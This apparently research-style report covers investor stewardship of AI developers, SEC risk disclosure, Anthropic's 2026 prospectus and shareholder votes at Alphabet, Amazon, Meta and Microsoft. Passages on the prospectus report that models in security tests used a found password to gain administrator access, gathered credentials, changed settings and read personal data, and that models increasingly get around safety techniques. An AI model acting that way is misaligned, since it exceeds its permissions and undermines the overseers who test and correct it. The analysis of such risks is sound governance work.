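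The coalition had the least success with the companies that matter most for catastrophic risk. Of the world's five largest technology companies, only Microsoft actively engaged with it. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta all had poor records of engagement, and Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's chips, did not respond. Some companies had ignored the investors' letters for three years, and others had become less willing to talk. On average, the companies that cooperated only with the Alliance's own research had twice the revenue of those that talked only to the investors, though a few very large companies account for much of that difference.

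Vanguard or BlackRock would probably get a meeting with Alphabet if they asked. The coalition's members have $11.3 trillion between them, but they spread it over thousands of companies, so their stake in any one developer is much smaller than that total suggests. A developer also loses little by ignoring them if it expects them to keep the shares. The Alliance concludes that investors need a planned series of increasingly strong steps for companies that do not reply. A member could, for example, announce that it will vote against a director after a second unanswered letter.

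In October 2026 a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion published joint expectations of companies on AI governance. Caldecott, who directs sustainable finance research at Oxford, summarises these as published principles and policies, evidence that companies carry them out, board oversight, and impact assessments. The dollar total and the requests are both very close to those of the Collective Impact Coalition, so the statement probably comes from the same group or an overlapping one. Caldecott thought the statement important, and pointed out that the coalition took no position on issues that divide investors, such as whether developers should release their most capable models openly.

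### Responsible AI and catastrophic risk

None of the policy wording that Majority Action collected mentions biological weapons, dangerous capabilities or an AI system escaping its developer's control. The harms it names are mostly discrimination, privacy violations, misinformation, job losses and emissions. Most of the engagement that the brief describes also concerns harms of this kind. CalSTRS, the California teachers' fund, talked to 18 companies in 2025 about how AI affects their workers, and Connecticut's funds are asking how AI is affecting jobs.

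Calvello, the police pension trustee, argued in Institutional Investor that the industry has confused two distinct kinds of risk. What investors call responsible AI concerns whether companies use existing systems fairly and legally. Frontier safety concerns whether a system will do what its developers intend under stress or as it becomes more capable. He found almost no frameworks, working groups or stewardship programmes devoted to frontier safety.

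The gap exists partly because of where investors see their exposure. A global portfolio contains hundreds of banks, retailers and hospitals that use AI but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. Amundi, one of the coalition's leaders, finds that a large share of the social risk in investors' portfolios lies with companies deploying AI. Federated Hermes, another manager, focuses on smaller application software firms because their executives are easier to meet and because they decide how AI reaches ordinary users. Both positions make sense for bias and jobs but work badly for catastrophic risk, because a software firm that rents access to a model usually can't tell whether the model could help someone build a weapon, while the developer can at least test for it.

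Some investors have considered the longer-term risks and set them aside. Railpen's report on AI governance calls AI's long-term capabilities and risks "virtually unknown" and concentrates on the short and medium term, which it considers much clearer. Trustees have limited time, and they can ask a company little about a risk nobody can describe. But developers now describe some of these risks themselves, and in 2026 the press reported a loss of control during a security test. Railpen's argument is also weaker than it seems, because English trustees may give weight to a risk they cannot quantify.

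Existing policies could still cover catastrophic risk with little rewriting. Norges Bank's 2023 expectations already include human control, additional safeguards for systems that pose severe risks, and independent verification, so it could ask Alphabet for outside testing of its most capable models before release without adding a new expectation. The coalition's request for impact assessments could also extend to catastrophic risk. An engineered pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, so a human rights assessment of a frontier model would arguably be incomplete if it left out biological weapons.

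Other investors' documents provide a more limited basis for stewardship over frontier AI developers. SHARE's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Canadian briefing, lists "control of technologies" among the systemic issues that AI raises, alongside employment and climate change. The phrase could refer to humans losing control of AI, or to a few companies having too much control over it. *The AI challenge*, from the British pension provider Scottish Widows, supports voting against companies that lack transparency or risk management. Investors could apply this policy before any harm occurs, but the document's examples are bias checks, explainability and human oversight of important decisions.

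When an investor's policy is worded generally, a company can choose the reading that suits it. Suppose Norges Bank asks Alphabet about independent verification, and Alphabet truthfully replies that an outside firm has audited its AI systems for bias. That answer fits the published expectation, but to learn anything about catastrophic risk, the fund has to ask which dangerous abilities outside testers looked for, in which model, and whether they finished before its release. If the policy included those questions, the next employee to handle Alphabet would not have to come up with them again.

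The shortage of practical ideas extends beyond individual funds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) found that people who work on AI governance pay little attention to investors. The initiative held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries and conducted 60 interviews about what investors could realistically aim for and what help they would need. Most participants came from stewardship teams, which would have to turn general worries into questions for companies.

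### Questions that divide investors

A joint statement can attract investors with $11 trillion in assets because it avoids the hardest questions. An investor who wants AI development to slow down and one who wants it to speed up can both ask for a board committee, but they disagree when the committee has to decide whether to release a model.

*What do you believe about AI?*, a research note that Caldecott and his colleagues published on 29 October 2026, asks investors to take a position on fifteen questions about AI. Five are about the most advanced models, including whether progress should slow and whether developers should have to allow outside audits. Three are about power, such as whether regulators should prevent a few alliances of AI labs and cloud companies from dominating the industry. The other seven are about how people use AI, including for military work. Each question has two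 possible answers, so there are 32,768 possible sets of beliefs.

Caldecott finds that in practice investors' beliefs about AI come in combinations, and he describes seven types of investor who hold the most recognisable ones. One type fears catastrophe and another fears delay. The other five worry most about, respectively, a rival power taking the lead, harm to workers and children, concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology, and a collapse in the value of AI investments. Investors who worry about a collapse might, like those who fear catastrophe, want developers to slow down, but only because they think developers are spending too much.

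The note is part of *Silicon Boundaries*, a project run by the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and the research organisation Theia Finance Labs. The project borrows the idea of a safe operating space from environmental science. If society uses more AI than it can absorb, it risks instability, and if it uses less than it could, it loses benefits and strands the capital invested in data centres. Regulation, training and strong institutions can enlarge the space. The first version of the framework has 45 boundaries in nine categories, from mental health to financial stability, and one category covers safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence.

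The project's scenarios can help a fund see that AI's effects on society and on the fund's investments do not always move together. In "Luddite", regulation and public backlash hold AI back, so society is safer but AI investments lose value. In "Gilded Cage", AI does serious social harm while the investments hold up. "Icarus" combines harm with losses, and in "Goldilocks" the fund avoids both. A fund heavily invested in AI companies would do better financially in Gilded Cage than in Luddite, at least until the harm reached the rest of its portfolio.

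The framework's creators are still defining its thresholds and indicators. The project's first report, *Silicon Boundaries* (2026), acknowledges that the science does not yet establish how the amount of computing relates to the boundaries. A fund can use the framework to organise a discussion, but not yet to show that Alphabet has crossed a boundary. On Caldecott's draft reading, Anthropic alone touches at least 20 of the 45 boundaries, so an investor with one meeting a year would have to decide which of them to raise.

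Trustees also need to be careful with the word "should". Most of the fifteen questions ask how AI ought to develop, and Megarry told the miners' trustees to put aside personal views of that kind. It is safer to use the note to ask what each answer would mean for the members' money. For example, "Developers should submit to independent audit" becomes "we expect audited developers to be less likely to cause losses that hurt this portfolio". A colleague can challenge that statement with evidence, and the fund's staff can apply it when voting on the next resolution on safety testing.

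## What do AI companies tell investors about catastrophic risk?

A trustee who expects audited developers to cause fewer losses has to find out which developers have been audited and what the auditors found. The obvious place to start is the companies' SEC filings. Companies have to describe risks to their shareholders in these filings, and those risks differ from the risks to everyone else.

### What a company must disclose

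A company that sells shares to the American public gives buyers a prospectus, and once listed it publishes an annual report. Both contain risk factors, which an SEC rule defines as the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. The company does not have to estimate how likely any of them is. If the risk factors change materially during the year, the company discloses the changes in its next quarterly report.

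The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. That test is hard to apply to events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the manufacturer Basic had falsely denied in public that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who had sold too cheaply sued, and Basic argued that talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on a price. The court held instead that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and how much it would matter to the company.

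By that test, catastrophic AI risk is easily material to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a $2 trillion company loses all its value is an expected loss of $2 billion, more than three times Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

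But shareholders can lose only what they invested. A disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would therefore count no more in this calculation than one that only bankrupted Anthropic. The State of AI, a news site, wrote before Anthropic filed that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. It added that competent lawyers could call human extinction either the most material risk factor ever or a category error.

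The test also requires less disclosure from bigger companies. Alphabet earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from online advertising, according to *Item 1A. Risk Factors* in its annual report. An incident that would ruin Anthropic might cost Alphabet only a small part of its value, so Alphabet could have less to disclose about an equally dangerous model.

### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Many of the risks are ordinary, such as losing key staff or running short of computing power.

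Anthropic warned of loss of control, saying that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan highlighted a less familiar risk, which is that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect the misalignment, because Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also doubted that the entire insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident.

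Anthropic was more definite about weapons. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already circumvented them.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus also describes break-ins by four Anthropic models during security tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

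A week later, Anthropic amended the filing to tell investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. This disclosure is more specific and timely than most risk factors.

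A trustee who wants a financial reason to write to Anthropic can now quote the company's prospectus, and so can a fund member who sues trustees for ignoring catastrophic risk. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier AI developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm Anthropic too. This warning helps a fund argue that it should care about safety across the whole industry.

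Critics think Anthropic still softened the message. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The main sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", so Anthropic reports the concern without saying that it shares it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote at great length about risks to shareholders and very little about risks to the public, and proposes a second prospectus on risks to the public. Anthropic was following the SEC's rule, which requires companies to disclose only risks to the investment.

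### The other developers' filings

SpaceX's AI business took $12.7 billion of the company's $20.7 billion capital spending in 2025, according to its amended prospectus (*S-1/A*). In its best-known AI warnings, SpaceX told investors that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok, which have fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. It had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about sexualised images that Grok generated (*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). These costs already have claimants, so they pass the materiality test far more easily than a disaster that has not happened.

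Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have mostly described the risks of AI as bad output, legal trouble and expense. None of the annual reports they filed in 2025 appears to name loss of control over AI or help with weapons as a risk. The table compares those reports with Anthropic's prospectus. Companies revise this wording every year, so a fund should check the current version before quoting it to a board.

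| Risk | Anthropic's 2026 prospectus | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, reports filed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Named, with examples from tests | Not named. Microsoft came closest, with a warning about AI incidents that harm society |
| Weapons misuse | Named, including chemical and biological weapons | Not named. Meta and Alphabet warned about harmful content |
| Model theft | Touched on, in a warning about systems being "replicated" | General warnings about cyberattacks and stolen information |
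| Cost of pausing | Possible delays to releases, and computing bills that continue regardless | Not named. The companies warned that heavy AI spending might not pay off |

Investors can't tell from the difference in disclosure which developer is safest. Anthropic depends entirely on AI and was selling shares for the first time, so it had more to disclose and more to fear from omissions. If investors punished it for candour, other developers would have a reason to disclose less.

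### What would a pause cost?

To judge whether a developer would hold back a dangerous model, investors need to know how much doing so would cost. Anthropic's filings contain the information needed to calculate that cost, but investors have to do the calculation themselves.

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) counts at least $582 billion in commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel, and $96 billion in cash. Scherer worries that the company won't be able to pay. The commitments also matter for safety, because a company with such large fixed bills has a strong reason to keep releasing products.

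Anthropic appears able to afford a short delay. If holding back a new model for 90 days cost it a quarter of its revenue over that period, it would lose about $4.2 billion, based on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. It could cover that loss from cash many times over. It also raised about $79 billion before fees by selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, based on figures published when it priced the offering (Anthropic, 2026). A halt of several years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic would still owe most of its bills even if it had nothing new to sell. Mills notes that missing some payments could also trigger defaults on other agreements.

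Governments can impose delays too. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against export controls on its models. So a fund doesn't need to mention catastrophe when it asks any developer to estimate the cost of a delay.

### What California and the EU already require

Some of the most useful information comes from disclosures that AI law requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they protect its weights, and how they use outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion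 of damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks and the part outsiders played in it. They usually do this in a system card, a public report on a model's abilities and safety tests. They must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries of them, starting in 2027. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security.

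The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models assess the risk of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where this helps reduce the risks. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

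Regulators in both places therefore see much more than shareholders do. Developers also publish material voluntarily, but much of it describes process. Google (2026), for instance, describes a "multi-layered approach" that combines human expertise, user feedback and automated systems. An investor cannot tell from this whether Google has ever delayed a release.

As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its stated purpose. Experts thought its arrangements left it wide leeway in how it measures this, according to *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026).

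### Five disclosures worth asking for

An investor who read all of this material still could not compare two developers' test results, learn about most incidents, or judge whether anyone would stop a profitable release. American listed companies are not allowed to give material information only to selected shareholders, so a fund has to ask them to publish it instead of relying on private meetings.

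A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Investors need to know how close each model is to a threshold, because crossing one can delay a release or raise its cost. System cards cover this at release, but by then the company may have used the model for internal research for months. Developers could reasonably refuse to publish details that would help an attacker, but saying only whether a model is below, near or above a threshold would reveal little. No large investor appears to have asked specifically for this information.

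When a company says that independent experts tested its model, investors need to know what access those experts had. They could have had a month with the final version or two days with an early one. Investors also need to know whether the experts could switch off the model's safeguards and whether the developer could block their findings. A company may object that disclosing these details would slow down releases or expose trade secrets, but those concerns apply more to giving evaluators access than to describing the access they had. Norges Bank's expectations and the questions from Calvello, the police pension trustee, cover outside verification only in general terms.

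Investors need to know about serious incidents because they are early warnings. But a model's escape from a test environment may cost the developer too little to be material, so securities law may not require the company to disclose it. Companies also fear that disclosure will bring lawsuits, bad headlines and copycats. Yet Anthropic described such an incident in some detail in its prospectus and still sold $81 billion of shares. One of Calvello's questions covers serious incidents.

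**Security of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the weights were stolen, shareholders would lose a valuable asset and everyone would face the risk of misuse. Under a 2023 SEC rule, a listed company must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, which should cover a major theft. California's law treats stolen weights as a critical incident only if someone dies or is hurt. No company will publish the details of its defences, but it could state which security standard it aims for, such as one of the five levels that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024, and whether an outside auditor agrees that it meets that standard. Investors do not seem to have asked for this, though they routinely ask about cybersecurity in general.

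Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead with a release relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose the same danger, the board and the trust that elects most of it must also approve. Sharma, an adviser on AI standards, thinks investors should ask whether this authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. He wants boards to record every override before release and to model a 90-day delay in advance. A company might refuse because a written rule limits its managers and can be quoted by lawyers. Calvello's question about whether anyone has ever halted a deployment is a useful check, because the authority to stop a release may not work in practice if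 nobody has used it.

### When a safety claim can end in court

Investors who buy after a false statement can sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They must show that the statement was material, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to support a suit, but a false statement that outside experts tested a model before release is specific enough.

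Risk factors can be misleading too. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but Alphabet's next two quarterly reports said its risk factors had not materially changed. Rhode Island's public pension fund led a lawsuit, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors when it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that warned its models "could" escape its controls when it knew that one already had. SpaceX seems alert to this danger. Its prospectus says that its risk factors are not a representation about whether any of the risks has already occurred, although a court might give such a general disclaimer little weight.

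Buyers in an IPO have stronger rights. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, they can sue over a material error or omission in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. The law that shields many honest forecasts from lawsuits does not cover IPOs. But damages count only losses below the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day and still held the shares at $90 would recover nothing, while at $60 they could claim up to $23 a share. Investors must also sue within three years of the offering, so a disaster in 2030 would be too late for a Section 11 claim.

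No investor appears to have sued a developer over its claims about catastrophic risk. Most AI cases so far concern exaggeration. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for overstating how they used AI, and in 2025 Apple's shareholders sued over promised AI features that had not arrived. Ohio's public employees' pension fund brought a case closer to catastrophic risk in 2021, when it sued Meta for allegedly misleading investors about the harm its platforms did to children.

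Boeing may be the closest precedent for how securities law would apply to a catastrophe. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it knew of a safety problem with the flight-control software. Another 737 MAX crashed five months later. In 2022, after the two crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety, without admitting or denying them.

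Public statements by developers' employees could make such cases easier to bring. The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the danger in its prospectus, one of its alignment leads would be publicly contradicting the company. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include the warnings, regardless of what its managers believed.

The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to warn broadly and promise little. A fund that asks for a commitment to safety will probably get one that no court could enforce. The fund would do better to ask for a fact, such as the number of days that outside testers had with the final version of a model. A developer can publish that number without making a prediction, and it risks liability only if the number is wrong.

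## How have shareholders voted on AI at the listed developers?

A fund can file a shareholder proposal asking Alphabet how long outside testers had with one of its models, and shareholders can then vote on it. Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have voted on a range of AI proposals. They rejected every one at the four companies' most recent meetings, and the most popular won 18.4% of the vote. Founders' extra votes make support at Alphabet and Meta look lower than it is among other shareholders, but Alphabet's other shareholders also rejected every AI proposal.

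### The results so far

Support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The number of these proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026. The three companies receive most of the AI proposals that reach a vote.

Microsoft's shareholders rejected three proposals about AI risks to the business at its December 2024 annual meeting, as GeekWire reported in *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. They rejected another three AI proposals at the annual meeting on 5 December 2025. The table gives the main results from each company's latest completed meeting. Microsoft's figures come from the final count it published (Microsoft, 2025), and Alphabet's come from the totals it filed with the SEC.

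| Request | Alphabet, June 2026 | Meta, 2026 | Amazon, May 2026 | Microsoft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the use of data in AI | 12.2% | 10.2% | Not on the ballot | 13.4% |
| Report on meeting climate commitments as AI grows | 7.3% | 6.9% | 18.4% | Not on the ballot |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | Not on the ballot | Not on the ballot | Not on the ballot |
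| Audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7% | Not on the ballot | Not on the ballot | Not on the ballot |
| Report on AI tools for oil and gas | Not on the ballot | Not on the ballot | Not on the ballot | 8.8% |
| Report on censorship by generative AI | Not on the ballot | Not on the ballot | Not on the ballot | 0.7% |

An average over so few votes depends heavily on what shareholders propose that year. Requests repeated in 2026 won about as much support as in 2025. Support for the data request rose from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and fell by 0.1 points at Alphabet, while support for the climate request at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. Most of the latest fall in the average therefore probably comes from new requests that few investors supported, such as one for a report on water use in AI development, which won 1.5% at Alphabet.

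The drop between 2024 and 2025 is much larger, and it fits a wider decline. Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* finds that average support for all shareholder proposals at Amazon has fallen since 2022, when five of 15 resolutions won 40% or more. The change from 2025 to 2026 is too small to mean much, because sources can differ by more than that on a single vote. For the 2025 climate vote at Amazon, *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025), a list kept by ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, gives 23.2%, while Glass Lewis gives 20.1%.

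### The 0.001% at Amazon

Glass Lewis also reports that a proposal at Amazon for an AI advisory council, mainly of warehouse and other frontline workers, received just 0.001% of the vote. That figure is almost useless as a guide to investors' opinions, though Glass Lewis treats it as a sign that they dislike overriding boards.

The proxy statement Amazon (2026) sent shareholders before the meeting contains four shareholder proposals, none of them for the council. United for Respect (2026), a workers' organisation, prepared the council proposal as a floor resolution, which a shareholder raises at the meeting. Joan Morris, a warehouse worker from Georgia, presented it, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*. Large investors normally vote in advance on a form that lists only the items in the proxy statement, so nearly all of them would have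 had no chance to support the council.

The result may also lower the average. If Glass Lewis counted the council proposal as one of ten AI proposals in 2026, leaving it out would raise that year's average from 7.6% to about 8.4%.

### Reading a vote when founders control it

Alphabet's founders can defeat any proposal on their own, so their votes have to be subtracted to see what other shareholders wanted. One example is the proposal that asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share.

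Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on the proposal, including abstentions, and 3.85 billion of those (31%) were in favour. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 7.47 billion of the 14.18 billion available votes (52.7%). If they cast all of theirs against it, 79% of the other shareholders' 4.90 billion votes were in favour.

The 79% figure excludes 580 million votes attached to shares whose owners had given their brokers no instructions. Brokers may vote such shares on the choice of auditor but not on shareholder proposals, so those shares were not voted on the equal voting proposal. Alphabet's turnout of 91.3%, or 12.95 billion votes, includes them, and starting from that total would incorrectly give 70%.

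*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* subtracts all the ten-vote shares, including those held by people other than the founders, and gets 96%. That figure is too high if some of those people supported the proposal or did not vote. Both methods assume that the founders cast all their votes against it. The table applies both methods to the AI proposals.

| Proposal at Alphabet, 2026 | Official result | Without the founders' votes | Without all ten-vote shares |
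|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting | 31.1% | 78.6% | 95.9% |
| Report on data used in AI | 12.2% | 30.9% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| Report on climate goals as AI grows | 7.3% | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| Audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Alphabet still has unequal voting rights because its founders control the company, but the proposal for audit committee oversight would have failed even without their votes. About nine in ten of the other votes were against it.

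The correction suggests that investors at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta held much the same view of the climate request. Support was 18.4% at Amazon, which has no ten-vote shares. At Alphabet it was 7.3%, or 18.5% without the founders' votes. At Meta, where ten-vote shares give Mark Zuckerberg 60.8% of the votes, the official 6.9% means that at least 17.6% of the other votes were in favour.

On data, however, Alphabet's shareholders other than its founders were more supportive than Microsoft's. The official results were similar, at 12.2% for Alphabet and 13.4% for Microsoft, but founders control Alphabet and not Microsoft. Among Alphabet's other shareholders, support was more than twice as high. One possible reason is Google's record on privacy. The 2025 version of the request, in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, cites a lawsuit over tracking people browsing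 in private mode.

### Has anyone asked about catastrophic risk?

None of the proposals on these four ballots was about catastrophic AI risks such as dangerous capabilities, weapons or loss of control.

The nearest proposal was for audit committee oversight at Alphabet. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reproduces it. The filers wanted the committee's charter to cover responsible AI development and any dangers from AI that "may impact the human rights of users and other stakeholders". The committee would also have reviewed Alphabet's AI strategy, regulatory risks, and whether the company was following its own AI policies.

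In October 2025 Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the charters of two board committees, and the filers wanted someone on the board to be responsible for them again. SHARE (2026), the Canadian group that filed the proposal with the fund manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA, complained that the board had "eliminated clear accountability" for AI's growing risks. The supporting statement cites familiar harms such as discrimination, inaccuracy and breaches of privacy. A committee with the proposed remit could also have looked at whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon, but the filers' argument was not about that.

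The data request is for an assessment of risks to the company "and to public welfare", but only risks that come from improper use of outside data. Shareholders could vote for it because they worried about copyright, surveillance or lawsuits.

The 9% support among Alphabet's independent shareholders therefore does not measure how many of them care about catastrophe. A request to publish how outsiders test models for dangerous abilities might win more or less support, and these votes give only indirect evidence about which.

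### How Norges Bank and the largest managers voted

Norges Bank Investment Management publishes its votes and the reasons for them, so it is the easiest large investor to study. At Alphabet in 2026, it opposed the proposals for audit committee oversight and for reports on AI data, water and climate. It supported the proposals for a report on AI-generated misinformation and another on customers' data, and voted for all ten directors.

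At Meta, Norges Bank Investment Management supported a proposal for a data protection assessment of AI chatbots but opposed the proposed reports on AI data and on data centres and climate. It says it also opposed the proposed climate report at Amazon and, in 2025, all three AI proposals at Microsoft, where it backed a proposed report on operating in countries with serious human rights problems.

Each time the fund opposed a request for AI oversight or an AI data report, it said the company did not appear to have "significant gaps" in how it managed or reported the risk. When it supported a report, it said it would consider supporting one where a company's disclosure "does not meet our needs as a financial investor". These are standard paragraphs, so it is unclear from them why the fund found Alphabet's disclosure inadequate on misinformation but adequate on data.

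They are still useful to anyone drafting a proposal on catastrophic risk. Norges Bank's published expectations call for independent verification of AI systems, but in practice its votes depend on whether it sees a gap in the company's disclosure. It would be more likely to support a proposal asking for a specific fact that Alphabet does not publish, such as what access outside testers had, than one asking the board to reorganise its committees.

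The fund also backed fewer sustainability proposals in 2025 than in 2024, 73 compared with 160, IPE reported. Its support does not guarantee a proposal many votes. It announced in advance that it would back the proposal on customers' data, which Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) describes as a call for transparency about governments' use of Google's cloud and AI. More than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion under management also supported the proposal. It won 6.0% of the vote, or about 15% excluding the founders' votes.

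Managers with similar portfolios have voted very differently. The study that found no support from Vanguard or State Street for AI-related resolutions also found that Fidelity backed more than 70% of them. At Alphabet, BlackRock has at least 321 million votes and Vanguard Capital Management about 436 million, based on their last reported holdings. The audit committee proposal won 461 million votes, so they cannot both have voted all their shares for it. The water report proposal won 185 million, so neither manager can have voted all its shares for that one.

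### Why is support so low?

Opposition from the largest managers explains a good part of the low support. Vanguard and State Street together own almost 14% of Microsoft. Assuming both opposed the 2025 data request, their support would have raised the vote from 13% to at least 30%. If BlackRock had also switched, the result would have been at least 40%, enough to embarrass a board but not a majority. But the managers' retreat cannot explain why some AI requests get so much more support than others on the same day.

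Glass Lewis thinks this is because investors will not override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and proposed a sensible solution. It also suggests that some investors feared overloading the audit committee. The results partly fit this explanation, since the proposal on how Alphabet's board should organise itself did worse than the requests for reports on misinformation and data. Alphabet's board also had a new risk and compliance committee, so an investor who wanted more oversight of AI might reasonably have thought the audit committee was the wrong place for it.

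Prescriptive wording cannot fully explain the low support, however, because the water proposal asked only for a report and received even less. Norges Bank has a standard paragraph for proposals it considers too prescriptive. It used that paragraph against another climate proposal at Amazon, but gave a different reason for opposing audit committee oversight at Alphabet.

Investors seem to have judged AI proposals more by what they requested than by who filed them. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026) lists Amazon's four shareholder proposals in 2026, which came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, climate campaigners with a Catholic investor, the conservative National Legal and Policy Center, and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. An investor on either the left or the right could easily distrust half of these filers. Proposals on plainly partisan subjects did get almost no support.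 At Alphabet, one on viewpoint diversity and one on politicised content moderation each won about 0.2% of the vote. But the National Legal and Policy Center also filed the data request at Alphabet, which won more support than every other AI proposal there, including those from church funds and ethical investors.

Alphabet's shareholders did not simply trust the board. Most independent shareholders wanted to end the founders' control. Executive pay officially won 81% support, but only about 51% without the founders' votes, or 41% without any of the ten-vote shares. Investors this critical of a board may still think it knows more than they do about managing AI, and Norges Bank voted that way. It opposed Alphabet on pay and share classes but saw no significant gap in the company's oversight of AI.

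Investors appear more willing to act when they can point to something that has already gone wrong. Two human rights proposals at Microsoft in December 2025 won 27.5% and 26.3% of the vote, about twice the share of the most popular AI proposal on the same ballot. According to GeekWire, they followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. The proposal that won 26.3% goes to another vote in December 2026, and its filers hold almost four times as much Microsoft stock as the year before. One of the filers, quoted by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, reports that a proposal for a human rights assessment at the data analysis company Palantir won 56% of the non-insider vote.

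A filer worried about catastrophic risk could likewise cite models' break-ins during security tests, which are documented failures. But a proposal about an event that has not yet happened would have to persuade investors who have mostly wanted to see a problem first.

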